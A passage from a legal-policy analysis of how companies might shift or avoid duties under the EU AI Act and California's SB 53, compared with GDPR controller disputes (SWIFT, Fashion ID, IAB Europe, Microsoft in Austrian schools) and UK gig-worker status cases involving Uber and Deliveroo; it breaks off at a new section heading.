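The customer has a matching incentive to steer a model with written instructions instead of retraining it. This may work with a scorer that is already high-risk, because new instructions look more like ordinary use than retraining does. But the customer cannot rely on this, because Schnurr suggests that future guidance should list the kinds of change that can affect compliance, including revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.

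A company can become the provider of a high-risk system just by prompting a general-purpose assistant. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully engineered prompt, and receives a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it gave the assistant a high-risk purpose, even though it did not change the model. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if HR staff rank candidates themselves and use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare qualifications. If so, a great many ordinary employers would be providers.

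A separate threshold determines when retraining triggers the duties that attach to the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a customer becomes the provider of a new model if its retraining takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, far more than an employer would use to adapt a model to its own data. An employer that avoids retraining for legal reasons therefore has much more reason to worry about modifying a high-risk system than about becoming a model provider.

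A customer may also be able to avoid the modification rule by changing a system in small steps. Ten minor updates, none of them substantial, could together produce a very different system. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether such updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to compliance costs. The check seems worthwhile for hiring systems, because the alternative is to compare each version only with the one before.

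Risk can change even when no company has substantially modified its system. Schnurr describes a hospital that connects four vendors' systems. One estimates patients' surgical risk, and its score feeds an anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm. The first vendor recalibrates its score under a plan it had declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the adviser and the alarm now receive scores that differ from those their vendors tested them on, and the alarm may work less well. Article 25 assigns responsibility to whoever makes a change, which doesn't help much when the danger comes from how different companies' systems interact.

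### Whose name is on the product

A developer can also avoid becoming the provider. If a reseller commissions the scorer and markets it under its own brand from the start, the reseller is the provider and the developer is only a supplier. A reseller that rebrands a scorer already on the market also becomes the provider, unless a contract allocates the obligations differently. The Act does not specify whether an authority must respect such a contract when deciding whom to fine.

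The choice of reseller affects the maximum fine. In the earlier example, a vendor with a turnover of €100 million risked a fine of up to €3 million. An independent reseller with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000, which is 3% of its turnover. Suppose that complying would cost €40,400, whether on time or as a late retrofit, and the paperwork for the arrangement €10,000. The arrangement saves €30,400 if it goes undetected, while detection would cost up to €100,400 for the fine and the retrofit. The break-even probability of detection is therefore 30%, compared with 1% for a €3 million fine. A reseller that ignores its duties is evading the law, but the developer has lawfully sold to a company with little to lose. The developer would still suffer if an authority took the product off the market, and cautious customers may avoid such a small provider.

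The developer would gain less by using its own subsidiary. The Act bases fines on the turnover of the "undertaking". It doesn't define the word, but in EU competition law an undertaking covers companies under common control. The 2026 amendments support reading the Act the same way, because they refer to several providers belonging to one undertaking.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new versions of Article 75. Under the old version, the European Commission's AI Office could supervise a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same provider had developed both. A developer could have put its model in one company and its chatbot in a sister company, then argued that the AI Office had no authority over the chatbot. The new version extends that authority to cases where the model and system come from different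 providers in the same undertaking, with exceptions for areas such as finance and law enforcement. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by the need for coherence and effectiveness, and do not mention any developer that had exploited the gap.

Small and medium-sized firms may run a simpler quality management system only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, so a large vendor cannot qualify by moving its scoring system into a small subsidiary. The condition also excludes some genuine start-ups, since a large investor can count as a partner.

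### Working on behalf of a public authority

Many uses in Annex III are high-risk only when a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses the system. Paragraph 80 of the draft guidelines includes contractors because the risk to fundamental rights is the same when an authority has someone else do the work. Under paragraph 81, a private company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated all or part of an activity to it, or has asked for its support in specific cases. A company acts on its own behalf if it does the work voluntarily or because the law requires it to.

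This is why the accounting firm that looks for money laundering is outside the law enforcement category, even though its findings may start a police investigation. If the police asked the firm to run the same software on one suspect's accounts, it would be acting on their behalf, though the suspect might not notice any difference.

A government can therefore keep screening software out of the law enforcement category by requiring companies to screen their customers instead of hiring them to do it. Governments have better reasons for such laws, mainly that companies already hold the data, so the effect on classification is probably a by-product. The distinction has some merit, because an accountant can report a client but has no power to arrest one. It is weaker if the police act on nearly every report.

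The same wording excludes software that lawyers use from the justice category because, as Cuatrecasas notes, lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority.

A private employer gains less from outsourcing, because the recruitment entry in Annex III applies whoever uses the system. If a recruitment agency runs the scorer and sends the employer 200 names, the scorer is still high-risk. But the agency becomes the deployer, and the employer probably sheds the deployer's duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee the system. Those duties pass to the agency, so the arrangement harms applicants only if the agency performs them worse than the employer would have. Firms have similarly argued over which of them is the "controller" under data protection law.

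### Borrowers with and without a company

The credit category covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. This includes sole traders and freelancers, even in their business dealings. A system that assesses only companies is outside the category, as long as its provider does not intend it to evaluate anyone's personal finances.

That condition is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's example of an owner who backs a company's loan. The Commission places the system outside the category, reasoning that the company, not the owner, is the main beneficiary.

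If a baker applies to borrow €50,000 for an oven as a sole trader, a bank system that evaluates the baker's debts, income and home is high-risk. If the baker instead forms a limited company and guarantees its loan, a system intended only for company loans could evaluate the same information without being high-risk. The bank can pursue the baker's home in either case if the bakery fails, so the baker risks almost as much with a company as without one.

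Lenders asked company owners for guarantees long before the AI Act, so the practice alone is not a sign of avoidance. It would be more suspicious if a lender stopped offering small loans to sole traders and told them to incorporate first. The lender would need two separate systems, or at least two sets of documents, because a system intended for both individuals and companies is high-risk.

According to another of the Commission's examples, scoring the owner of a business that isn't a separate legal entity does not count as evaluating a natural person if the system uses only business data. Many sole traders pay business and personal expenses from the same account, so a lender may have trouble meeting that condition.

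The final guidelines should drop the guarantee example or limit it to cases where the owner's finances are a minor factor. Otherwise, small business owners, who often pledge everything they have, would lose protection that someone borrowing for a holiday would keep.

### Running the model abroad

A firm could also move the AI outside the EU by letting a foreign company use the system and send back the results. Renting servers abroad would not be enough, because an EU employer that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer wherever the computers are.

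The Act also covers a foreign company that emails 10,000 scores to the employer, because Article 2(1)(c) applies to providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". According to Recital 22, this is meant to prevent circumvention. The recital's example is an EU company that contracts work out to a company abroad, which runs a high-risk system and returns the output.

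The argument becomes harder if an employee abroad reads the scores and sends a shortlist in their own name, a move Yew and colleagues predicted. The firm would argue that a person produced the shortlist. The recital does not settle the point, because it also refers to the system's output and because a recital cannot extend the article it explains.

The defence should fail if the employee only copies the highest scores, since the shortlist then just passes on the model's output. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice did not treat a similar division of labour as decisive and asked how strongly the lender relied on the score. The defence looks much stronger if the employee interviews applicants and often departs from the ranking. The territorial rule thus raises the same problem of nominal reviewers, except that the reviewer and the records are outside the EU.

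### Compute and revenue thresholds

Laws on the most powerful models often use numerical thresholds to define which developers they cover. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

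California's *SB 53*, signed on 29 September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (DLA Piper, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the obligations apply only to large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*).

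California's affiliate rule blocks the simplest restructuring, in which a developer puts its training runs in a subsidiary that sells nothing while the parent company earns $2 billion from the finished models. The state adds the two companies' revenue together, so the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer. But the rule covers only companies linked by control. Two independent companies with revenue of $300 million each could train a model together without either counting as a large frontier developer, and a partner with a big minority stake may not be an affiliate. Banks have responded similarly to size thresholds and to rules on foreign affiliates.

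A compute threshold can also miss capable models when nobody is trying to avoid it. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

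In *backslashN's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. That rules out one possible explanation, that Anthropic had left out a compute-intensive part of the training. But Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post, pointed out that "most" would still be accurate if the company's largest models had exceeded 10^26. If any did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California law, although the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its smaller models.

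Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept its models small to escape SB 53. Computing power is expensive, so a developer that can get the same result with less has good reason to do so. An authority looking only at the number of operations could not tell efficiency from avoidance, and the motive hardly matters for public safety. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years. California's Department of Technology has to assess the law annually, which gives the legislature a chance to update the compute threshold, but the legislature would have to keep doing so.

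OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. If a law set such a limit, a developer could stop pretraining just short of it and put its effort into later training.

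### Regulating the company in place of the model

These problems are an argument for entity-based regulation. The law would select companies by their revenue, spending on AI research or total computing power, then regulate how they develop and use AI as a whole. A company would still be covered if it trained one model more efficiently.

The approach also suits risks that arise before a developer releases anything. A developer could use an unreleased model internally for months, and a law triggered by release would not apply during that time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. These are facts about a company that could not be learned by examining a single model.

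There are serious objections to covering only large companies. As training gets cheaper, a small company may build a dangerous model that the law would miss. Revenue is a particularly poor measure of size, because a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing has none. Research spending would be better, though companies have some freedom in what they book as research. A size threshold also gives a company a reason to stay just below it, or to develop a model through a joint venture that no single owner controls. And a law that covered everything a large company does could burden its harmless products while a smaller rival sold the same ones freely.

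SB 53 combines both approaches by applying its full set of duties only to companies that have trained a frontier model and have high revenue. This protects large companies with modest models, but a developer can avoid the full duties by ceasing to meet just one of the conditions. A law that covered companies meeting either condition would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover more companies that pose little risk. For the few developers at the frontier, this broader version seems preferable, because Latham & Watkins describe SB 53's duties as policymaking and reporting without downstream liability, so the burden on a company covered unnecessarily would be fairly small.

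Entity-based regulation would do little for job applicants. An applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring tool is no better off if the tool's vendor is small, so hiring and credit need rules based on use.

### Which moves firms have made

No public evidence seems to show that a firm has made any of these moves to escape an AI rule. But several of them are already ordinary business practice, so that motive would be hard to prove.

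| Move | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow intended purpose | Legislators let the provider define the purpose | Vendors use it to pass duties to customers |
| Prompts in place of retraining | Customers adapt models with prompts | They choose prompts for legal reasons |
| Sale under a reseller's brand | The Act allows it and moves the duties | Developers pick resellers with little to lose |
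| Company loan with an owner's guarantee | Lenders already make such loans | Lenders push sole traders to incorporate |
| Foreign employee passes on AI results | Legislators anticipated offshore use in recital 22 | Firms present the results as human work |
| Model below a compute threshold | Kaplan reports it for most 2026 Claude models | Developers stay below on purpose |

### The employer's supervisors and its foreign affiliate

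Suppose the vendor has assessed its scorer only for warehouse jobs, but the employer's HR department also uses it for supervisor posts, which account for 300 of its 10,000 applications. Schnurr considers it ambiguous whether a wider purpose within one listed use is a substantial modification, so the employer can't be sure whether it is now the provider. If it is, it needs its own conformity assessment for 3% of its applications, and the earlier estimates of compliance costs ran from €23,850 to €400,000. Recruiters could instead read the 300 applications in 15 hours. The narrow purpose would then have reduced the use of an untested score, provided that someone in HR had read about the limit in the manual. If 5,000 of the applications were for supervisor posts, reading them would take 250 hours, and the employer might do better to pay the vendor for a wider assessment.

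The employer could instead have an affiliate outside the EU buy the scorer, run it and send back 200 names. If an employee of the affiliate copies the top 200 into an email, the Act should still apply, because the employer is using the scorer's output in the EU. If the affiliate's staff instead read all 10,000 files without seeing any scores, the scorer is unnecessary and the work takes 500 hours. At €10 an hour, that costs €5,000, which is less than the lowest compliance estimate.

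The employer is more likely to be tempted by an approach in between, where staff see the score and spend 15 seconds on each file. They would finish in about 42 hours and could truthfully report that they had looked at every application. An EU authority would need the affiliate's logs to find out how much staff relied on the score, and the employer might have only the 200 names.

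## What happened when firms contested who was a data controller under EU law?

EU data protection law has assigned duties by role since 1995, so its record of companies arguing over their roles is much longer than the AI Act's. Regulators and courts mostly looked at what each organisation did and gave its contracts little weight. The organisations usually lost at least part of the argument, though sometimes only after years and with modest consequences.

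### Controllers, processors and their duties

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, which the GDPR calls the "purposes and means" of processing. A processor handles the data for the controller and follows its instructions. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree who does what. An employer with 10,000 job applicants is normally a controller, and a vendor that scores them on the employer's instructions is a processor.

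| Duty under the GDPR | Controller | Processor |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Must have one | Relies on the controller's |
| Informing people | Must tell them what happens to their data | None |
| Requests to see or delete data | Must answer, normally within a month | Helps the controller |
| Data breaches | Notifies the authority within 72 hours, unless a risk is unlikely | Notifies the controller |
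| Impact assessment for risky processing | Carries it out | Helps the controller |
| Security | Must ensure it | Must ensure it |
| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | €10 million or 2% for most of its duties |

The processor's role is less demanding than the controller's, mainly because a processor hardly has to deal with the people whose data it holds. If 50 rejected applicants ask to see their data, the employer, as controller, must answer each of them, while the vendor, as processor, only has to help. A processor also owes compensation only if it breached its own duties or went against the controller's instructions. The directive that preceded the GDPR gave processors even fewer duties, so companies then had more reason to claim the role.

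### SWIFT and the banks

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, owned by financial institutions, that carries the messages banks use to make international payments. In 2006 it served more than 7,800 institutions and handled about 12 million messages a day, which included details such as the names of payer and payee. It stored every message for 124 days at two centres, one in the EU and one in the US. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas on the US centre. SWIFT had complied with 64 of them when the press revealed the data transfers in June 2006.

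SWIFT presented itself as only an intermediary that passed on messages for the banks, which would have made it a processor. The Article 29 Working Party, in *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), rejected this after considering SWIFT's "effective margin of manoeuvre". SWIFT's managers made decisions that a processor only following instructions could not have made on its own. They set the standards for payment messages, chose the location of the centres and changed services without needing the banks' consent. They also negotiated with the Treasury over the subpoenas and deliberately kept this from the banks.

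The regulators held the banks jointly responsible with SWIFT, though to a lesser degree. Some banks sat on SWIFT's board, and all of them could in principle have sent their messages another way.

SWIFT objected strongly, complaining in its *Global solution needed to balance data privacy concerns with security* that the regulators had turned down its repeated requests to meet. It also issued a rebuttal of more than 60 pages, according to Mondaq's *EU regulators fast to condemn SWIFT*. By June 2007 it was talking with the Belgian authority about compliance, EUbusiness (2007) reported. SWIFT then joined Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring data to the US, and added a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to be copied to the US. The Belgian authority closed its case in December 2008 and largely cleared SWIFT.

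The new centre probably helped bank customers more than the change of label did. But the benefit was partial, because in 2010 an EU-US agreement restored the Treasury's access to some of the European messages.

### Fan pages, doorstep notes and Like buttons

SWIFT held the data, but in three later cases the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether an organisation could be a controller of data it never saw.

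Wirtschaftsakademie, a German training company, ran a Facebook fan page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about the visitors. In 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to close the page because nobody had told visitors about the cookies. The company answered that Facebook alone was responsible for the cookies. In June 2018 the EU Court of Justice held that the two were joint controllers, because anyone who runs a fan page lets Facebook collect the data and helps to shape the processing by choosing which groups the statistics should describe. Facebook then published an agreement accepting primary responsibility for the statistics. A German appeal court did not uphold the original order until November 2021.

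The second dispute involved a religious community rather than a firm. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes on the people they visited, sometimes including their beliefs and family circumstances. The community argued that preaching was each member's own religious practice, and that the community neither required the notes nor had access to them. In July 2018 the Court held that a community that organises, coordinates and encourages such preaching can be a joint controller with its members, even if it has no access to the notes and gave no written instructions about them. Finland's highest administrative court then reinstated an order that barred the community from collecting the notes unless it met the legal requirements.

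Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's Like button on its website. The button sent each visitor's IP address and browser details to Facebook, even if the visitor did not click it or have an account. The shop argued that it could not influence what data the browser sent or what Facebook did with them. In July 2019 the Court considered each stage of the processing separately. It held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and sending them to Facebook, because it had chosen to add the button and gained publicity from it, but was not responsible for what Facebook did afterwards. Websites therefore had to inform visitors and, where the law required consent, obtain it before the button sent anything. Facebook added joint-control terms for its website tools in 2020.

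The judgments made it much harder to avoid being a controller by leaving the data with someone else, but they did not make every platform user a controller. In July 2025 a court in Cologne held that the German government's press office was not a joint controller with Meta for the cookies on its Facebook page. Visitors could receive the same cookies on any other Facebook page, and the office could not set the terms of Meta's data collection. The data protection authority appealed.

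### IAB Europe: writing the rules without holding the data

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, was less directly involved with the data than Fashion ID. It runs a framework of rules and technical standards for recording whether people consent to personalised advertising. When someone answers a consent banner, software stores their choices in a code called a TC String, which advertising companies can read before they bid to show that person an advertisement.

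The Belgian Data Protection Authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 in February 2022. According to Orrick's *CJEU Issues Landmark Adtech Decision on Personal Data and Joint Control* (2024), the association argued that it had no access to its members' data and did not combine the codes with IP addresses, a step needed to identify anyone.

The Court of Justice rejected both points in March 2024. A TC String is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier by reasonable means, even if IAB Europe needs outside help to make the link. IAB Europe was a joint controller because it influenced the processing for its own purposes, set binding rules for it and could suspend members that broke them. DLA Piper's *CJEU ruling clarifies data protection and e-privacy issues* (2024) explains that the Court built on its earlier judgments, under which joint controllers need not share responsibility equally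 or have access to the data. But the Court also held in *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) that this role does not automatically extend to what third parties later do with the preferences, such as targeting advertisements.

The Belgian Market Court applied this ruling on 14 May 2025, and both sides welcomed the result. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) emphasises that the court confirmed the €250,000 fine and IAB Europe's joint control of users' preferences. IAB Europe (2025) emphasises that the court annulled the authority's decision on procedural grounds and limited the association's role to the creation and use of TC Strings. Both accounts are accurate. IAB Europe is still a controller, but avoiding responsibility for the advertising auctions is probably worth far more to it than the amount of the fine.

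Ashurst's *CJEU rules on joint controllership in TCF marketing related data processing* notes that companies in the framework must amend their privacy notices and conclude joint-control agreements. IAB Europe planned its own changes in 2023 and said after the 2025 ruling that it could make them quickly. Most of these changes are to documents, and internet users may not notice them.

### The functional test and Article 28(10)

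The European Data Protection Board drew on the judgments up to Fashion ID in its Guidelines 07/2020, which it finalised in July 2021. The guidelines set out a functional test, under which an organisation's role depends on its actual influence over the processing. A contract can be evidence of that influence, but the parties cannot choose their roles just by naming them in it.

The Board distinguishes between essential and non-essential means of processing data. Only a controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, about whom, for how long and who may see them. A processor may decide the non-essential means, which are practical details such as the software and some security measures. Two organisations can also become joint controllers without a common decision, if their separate decisions complement each other and the processing would not be possible without both.

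The test is harder to apply to standard products because the supplier has made many of the choices before the customer arrives. The Board says the customer remains the controller if it examines the service and approves how it works. But a small employer may just accept the vendor's terms, so it can have as little real control as a recruiter who approves a list in bulk.

Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding the purposes and means of processing itself counts as a controller for that processing. If the vendor in the hiring example copies the 10,000 CVs to train its next scorer, although the employer asked only for scores, it remains a processor for the scoring but becomes the controller for the training. It then needs its own legal basis and normally has to inform 10,000 people with whom it has no contract.

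The vendor might try to prevent this by adding "product improvement" to the employer's standard instructions. That probably would not work, because the vendor would still be pursuing its own purpose.

### Microsoft and the Austrian schools

In August 2023 the father of an Austrian pupil asked what data Microsoft 365 Education, the software her school used, held about her. According to the campaign group noyb, which represented her, the school could give only minimal information because it had no access to the data Microsoft held. Microsoft referred the family to the school's side as the organisation that ran the software. In June 2024 the pupil filed a complaint against the school, the regional education board, the education ministry and Microsoft's American parent company.

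Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was a processor for the schools and that the American parent was only the subsidiary's sub-processor. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), had to settle the roles first, because only controllers have to fulfil people's rights over their data. It decided in October 2025 that the school and the ministry were joint controllers for using the software. It also found that the American parent was a controller for data it used for its own purposes, such as "business modelling" and internal reporting.

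Some of the evidence came from an information sheet for Austrian schools that listed these purposes. Microsoft dismissed the sheet as a marketing paper but acknowledged in its submission to the authority that it used data for certain business activities. The ministry could not explain what business modelling meant or which cookies the software set, so it could hardly have given instructions about them. The authority dismissed the complaint against the regional board, which had played no part in the choice of software.

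The authority also ruled that the school and the ministry could not excuse an incomplete answer by saying they lacked access to the data. It gave them ten weeks, and Microsoft four weeks, to supply the missing information. Microsoft appealed on 11 November, according to noyb's *C079-01 Microsoft Corporation*.

The most recent decision, from January 2026, concerned cookies that Microsoft had placed on the pupil's devices without consent. The authority gave the company four weeks to stop using those that were not technically necessary. noyb (2026) reports that Microsoft again named its Irish subsidiary as the company in charge, but that the authority found that the American parent made the relevant decisions. Microsoft said it was reviewing the decision, according to SpaceDaily. No court ruling on either decision seems to be public, so the findings about Microsoft's role are not final.

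German authorities approached the same product, Microsoft 365, through its customers. *Richtungsweisende Bewertung der Datenschutzkonferenz zu Microsoft 365* explains that their joint assessment was addressed to the controllers who used it. These customers had to prove that their use was lawful, which they could not do while Microsoft used data for its own purposes without giving details. Three authorities have since accepted the product under conditions, as Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports. Regulators can thus put pressure on a supplier through its customers, if those customers are important enough for the supplier to negotiate with them.

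### Facebook changes the responsible company

None of these organisations seems to have adopted its structure to escape data protection law. They relied on existing arrangements when a regulator or claimant challenged them. Facebook, by contrast, changed its arrangements just before a new law took effect.

Until spring 2018, all Facebook users outside the US and Canada had a contract with Facebook Ireland, which was also the controller of their data. The GDPR covers personal data processed in the context of an EU establishment's activities, wherever the people concerned live, so it would have applied to almost 1.9 billion users. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, it emerged that Facebook would move about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to its American company. LinkedIn made a similar change for its non-European users.

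Facebook said that it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere and that the GDPR required particular wording in its notices. Even if it kept that promise, a user in Kenya lost the right to enforce it under the GDPR. The timing suggests that the new law was at least part of the reason for the move, and Facebook's explanation also refers to it.

The same move would not have worked for users in Germany, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It is less certain to have worked for users elsewhere, because under the functional test Facebook Ireland could still have been a controller if staff in Ireland had continued to decide how to use, for example, Kenyan users' data. No court seems to have ruled on this. Facebook's position was probably stronger than Microsoft's in Austria, because it assigned the users to the parent company, where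 a technology group usually makes its main decisions. A change of company therefore seems most likely to succeed if the new company actually makes the decisions and the affected people live outside the law's territory.

### The case against broad joint control

Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice on Fashion ID, warned that making everyone responsible for data processing could leave nobody responsible in practice, because the company with real control could shift blame to the others. He also asked where responsibility would end if it covered anyone who made the processing possible, since that would include an electricity supplier.

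The Court met part of this objection by limiting each controller's responsibility to the stages of processing it influences, as it did for Fashion ID and later IAB Europe. The GDPR addresses the rest by letting people exercise their rights against any of the joint controllers, whatever the controllers have agreed among themselves, and by making each controller involved in unlawful processing liable to the victim for all the damage it causes, unless the controller proves that it was in no way responsible. A controller that pays in full can recover the others' shares from them.

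These rules mean the victim doesn't have to work out who did what, but they do not give a school access to Microsoft's servers. The Austrian pupil waited more than two years for a decision, even with a specialist organisation representing her. But if the law had accepted each party's description of its own role, she might have had nobody to ask about the data that Microsoft used for itself. For that reason, the broad reading of control seems better than the narrow one, though it works best when the authority also pursues the company with the most influence. In Wirtschaftsakademie, the authority spent ten years pursuing a training company whose page was one of millions.

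The Court still interprets "controller" broadly. It has held that platform operators can be controllers even if they do not know what their users have posted, according to a summary of the judgment in Loschelder's newsletter.

### What carries over to providers and deployers

The AI Act's definition of a deployer is fairly close to the functional test, because it depends on who uses a system under their own authority. Courts will probably give little weight to a contract that calls the employer a "recipient of results" if its staff run the scorer every day. The controller cases might also support treating an employer as a deployer when it sets the criteria but lets an agency run the scorer, much as Wirtschaftsakademie chose its target groups. That argument is less certain, because influencing how someone else uses a system may not count as using it.

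Provider status under the AI Act depends more on form than controller status does, because the provider is largely whoever's name is on the product. A developer can therefore make every technical decision and still not be the provider. By contrast, SWIFT could not have become a processor under EU data protection law by putting a bank's name on its messages. The declared purpose also matters more under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, a vendor that trains on applicants' CVs is the controller for that training even if its manual says it does not train on them.

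The AI Act also has no joint providers, since Article 25 moves the provider role from one company to another. This avoids the confusion that Bobek described, but a court cannot treat a powerful developer and a small reseller as joint providers the way the Court of Justice treated Facebook and Wirtschaftsakademie as joint controllers.

Lack of access is likewise a better defence under the AI Act than under data protection law, at least for some duties. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs only if they control them. An employer that leaves all the logs with its vendor avoids that duty, whereas the Austrian school remained responsible for data it could not see.

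The AI Act and the GDPR both apply to the applicant scorer, so a company that changes its role under one does not necessarily change it under the other. If the developer sells the scorer under a reseller's brand but trains its next model on the applicants' CVs, it is no longer the scorer's provider under the AI Act. It is still a controller under the GDPR for that training, so it must inform the applicants and answer their requests. The GDPR does not require the developer to put the scorer through the AI Act's conformity assessment, which is the reseller's responsibility.

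## What happened when platforms classified workers as self-employed?

A company can classify someone as self-employed in a contract and still control nearly everything about the work, just as a company can be named a processor in a contract and still decide what happens to the data. Platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo engaged drivers and riders on self-employment contracts, and some later rewrote the contracts or redesigned their apps when they risked losing that classification. These disputes have run for about a decade, so there is evidence of what firms do after a court or legislature responds, but there is no such evidence yet for the AI Act.

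### What employment status triggers

British employment law divides working people into three categories. Employees have the full set of rights, including protection against unfair dismissal. "Workers", a wider group that includes some self-employed people, are entitled to the minimum wage, paid annual leave and certain other protections. People who run their own businesses have few of these rights.

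Deliveroo normally paid riders in Camden, north London, £3.75 per delivery in 2017, when the minimum wage was £7.50 an hour for people aged 25 and over. A rider who got only one delivery in an hour earned half the minimum, and could claim the difference only if classed as a worker. Workers are also legally entitled to 5.6 weeks of paid leave a year, which adds about 12% to the cost of each hour worked. Status can also determine who is responsible for safety. In UK Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026), a minister acknowledges that many delivery riders are self-employed and says that riders who use their own vehicles are responsible for keeping those vehicles safe.

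Software gave firms a new argument for classifying workers as self-employed. In *The Hacking of Employment Law*, Alexander and Tippett (2017) point out that the legal tests for employment assume a human manager who controls the work. When an app assigns the jobs, a firm can claim that nobody manages the person doing them. They call this a "regulatory hack", a term that covers breaking the law, lawful avoidance and conduct in between.

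Some hacks don't involve employment status. In another of Alexander and Tippett's examples, scheduling software sends staff home as they approach 40 hours in a week, when US overtime pay begins, and calls in others at the last minute. The employer may not break any rules, but the replacements then have to find childcare.

### Uber: purpose before contract

The UK Supreme Court's *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021) began as a test case brought by two London drivers. Uber argued that its Dutch company only supplied technology, that its London subsidiary was a booking agent, and that each ride took place under a contract between driver and passenger. Uber's standard contracts supported all three claims.

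The Court ruled unanimously for the drivers. It found no written contract between them and Uber London, so it inferred the relationship from what the parties did. It added that even a written agreement would have been the wrong starting point. Employment law protects people who have little say over their pay and conditions because they depend on an organisation that controls their work. That organisation usually writes the contract too, so starting with the contract would let it decide whether the law applied.

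The Court therefore looked at Uber's control over its drivers. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, and it limited contact between drivers and passengers so that no driver could build up a clientele. In this case, replacing managers with an app did not remove control, because Uber exercised much of it through the app. The app logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many trips, and drivers whose ratings stayed too low eventually lost access permanently.

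The Court held that drivers could be workers even though they chose when and how much to work. It also upheld the finding that working time included periods when a driver was logged in, within the licensed area and ready to accept trips. In March 2021 Uber began giving its British drivers holiday pay and a minimum wage, but it counted time only from when a driver accepted a trip, so it still avoided paying for the time drivers spent waiting.

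### Deliveroo's substitution clause

In November 2016 a union asked Deliveroo to negotiate over the pay and conditions of riders in Camden and Kentish Town. Deliveroo refused, and the union applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a quasi-judicial body that can order a company to recognise a union. The law limits this procedure to workers, who must undertake to do the work "personally".

Deliveroo sent its riders a new contract on 11 May 2017, shortly before the committee's first hearing. The committee found that the old contract had involved much more control, including strict uniform rules and a different attitude to substitutes. Under the new one, riders could have someone else make their deliveries at any time without asking Deliveroo. They could not choose anyone whose contract Deliveroo had ended for a serious breach, and they had to pay the substitute and take responsibility for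 that person's conduct.

Few riders used the substitution clause. In a Deliveroo survey, 14 of the 65 riders who answered the question had used a substitute or knew a rider who had. The committee wondered why a rider would use one, since a rider who didn't want to work could stay logged off. One rider explained that he regularly lent his account to a friend and kept 15–20% of the fee, which left the friend between £3.00 and £3.19 on a £3.75 delivery.

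The committee nevertheless found that the right to send a substitute was genuine, because Deliveroo had decided to grant it, did not police it and did not object when riders used it for profit. A rider who can send someone else has not promised to do the work personally, so the union's claim failed. The committee also seems to have accepted that the new terms would be allowed even if Deliveroo had introduced them to defeat the claim.

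The union could not challenge that finding on appeal. It had permission to argue only that the European Convention on Human Rights gave riders a right to collective bargaining. In *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this right requires an employment relationship, and that such a broad power of substitution was "totally inconsistent" with one. The court found further support in the riders' freedom to reject orders and work for competitors.

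Littleton Chambers' *Riders not workers*, written after the Deliveroo case's earlier stage in the Court of Appeal, recommends caution in using it. The committee made its findings before the Uber judgment, and the appeal courts did not review them. This could matter because the Court in Uber treated contract terms as void if, on an objective view, their object was to exclude employment protection, while the committee had considered Deliveroo's purpose immaterial. A tribunal that applied the Uber reasoning to a clause introduced weeks before a hearing might well view it less favourably. Deliveroo would still have a good reply, that its riders could actually do what the clause allowed.

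### What separates a paper right from a real one

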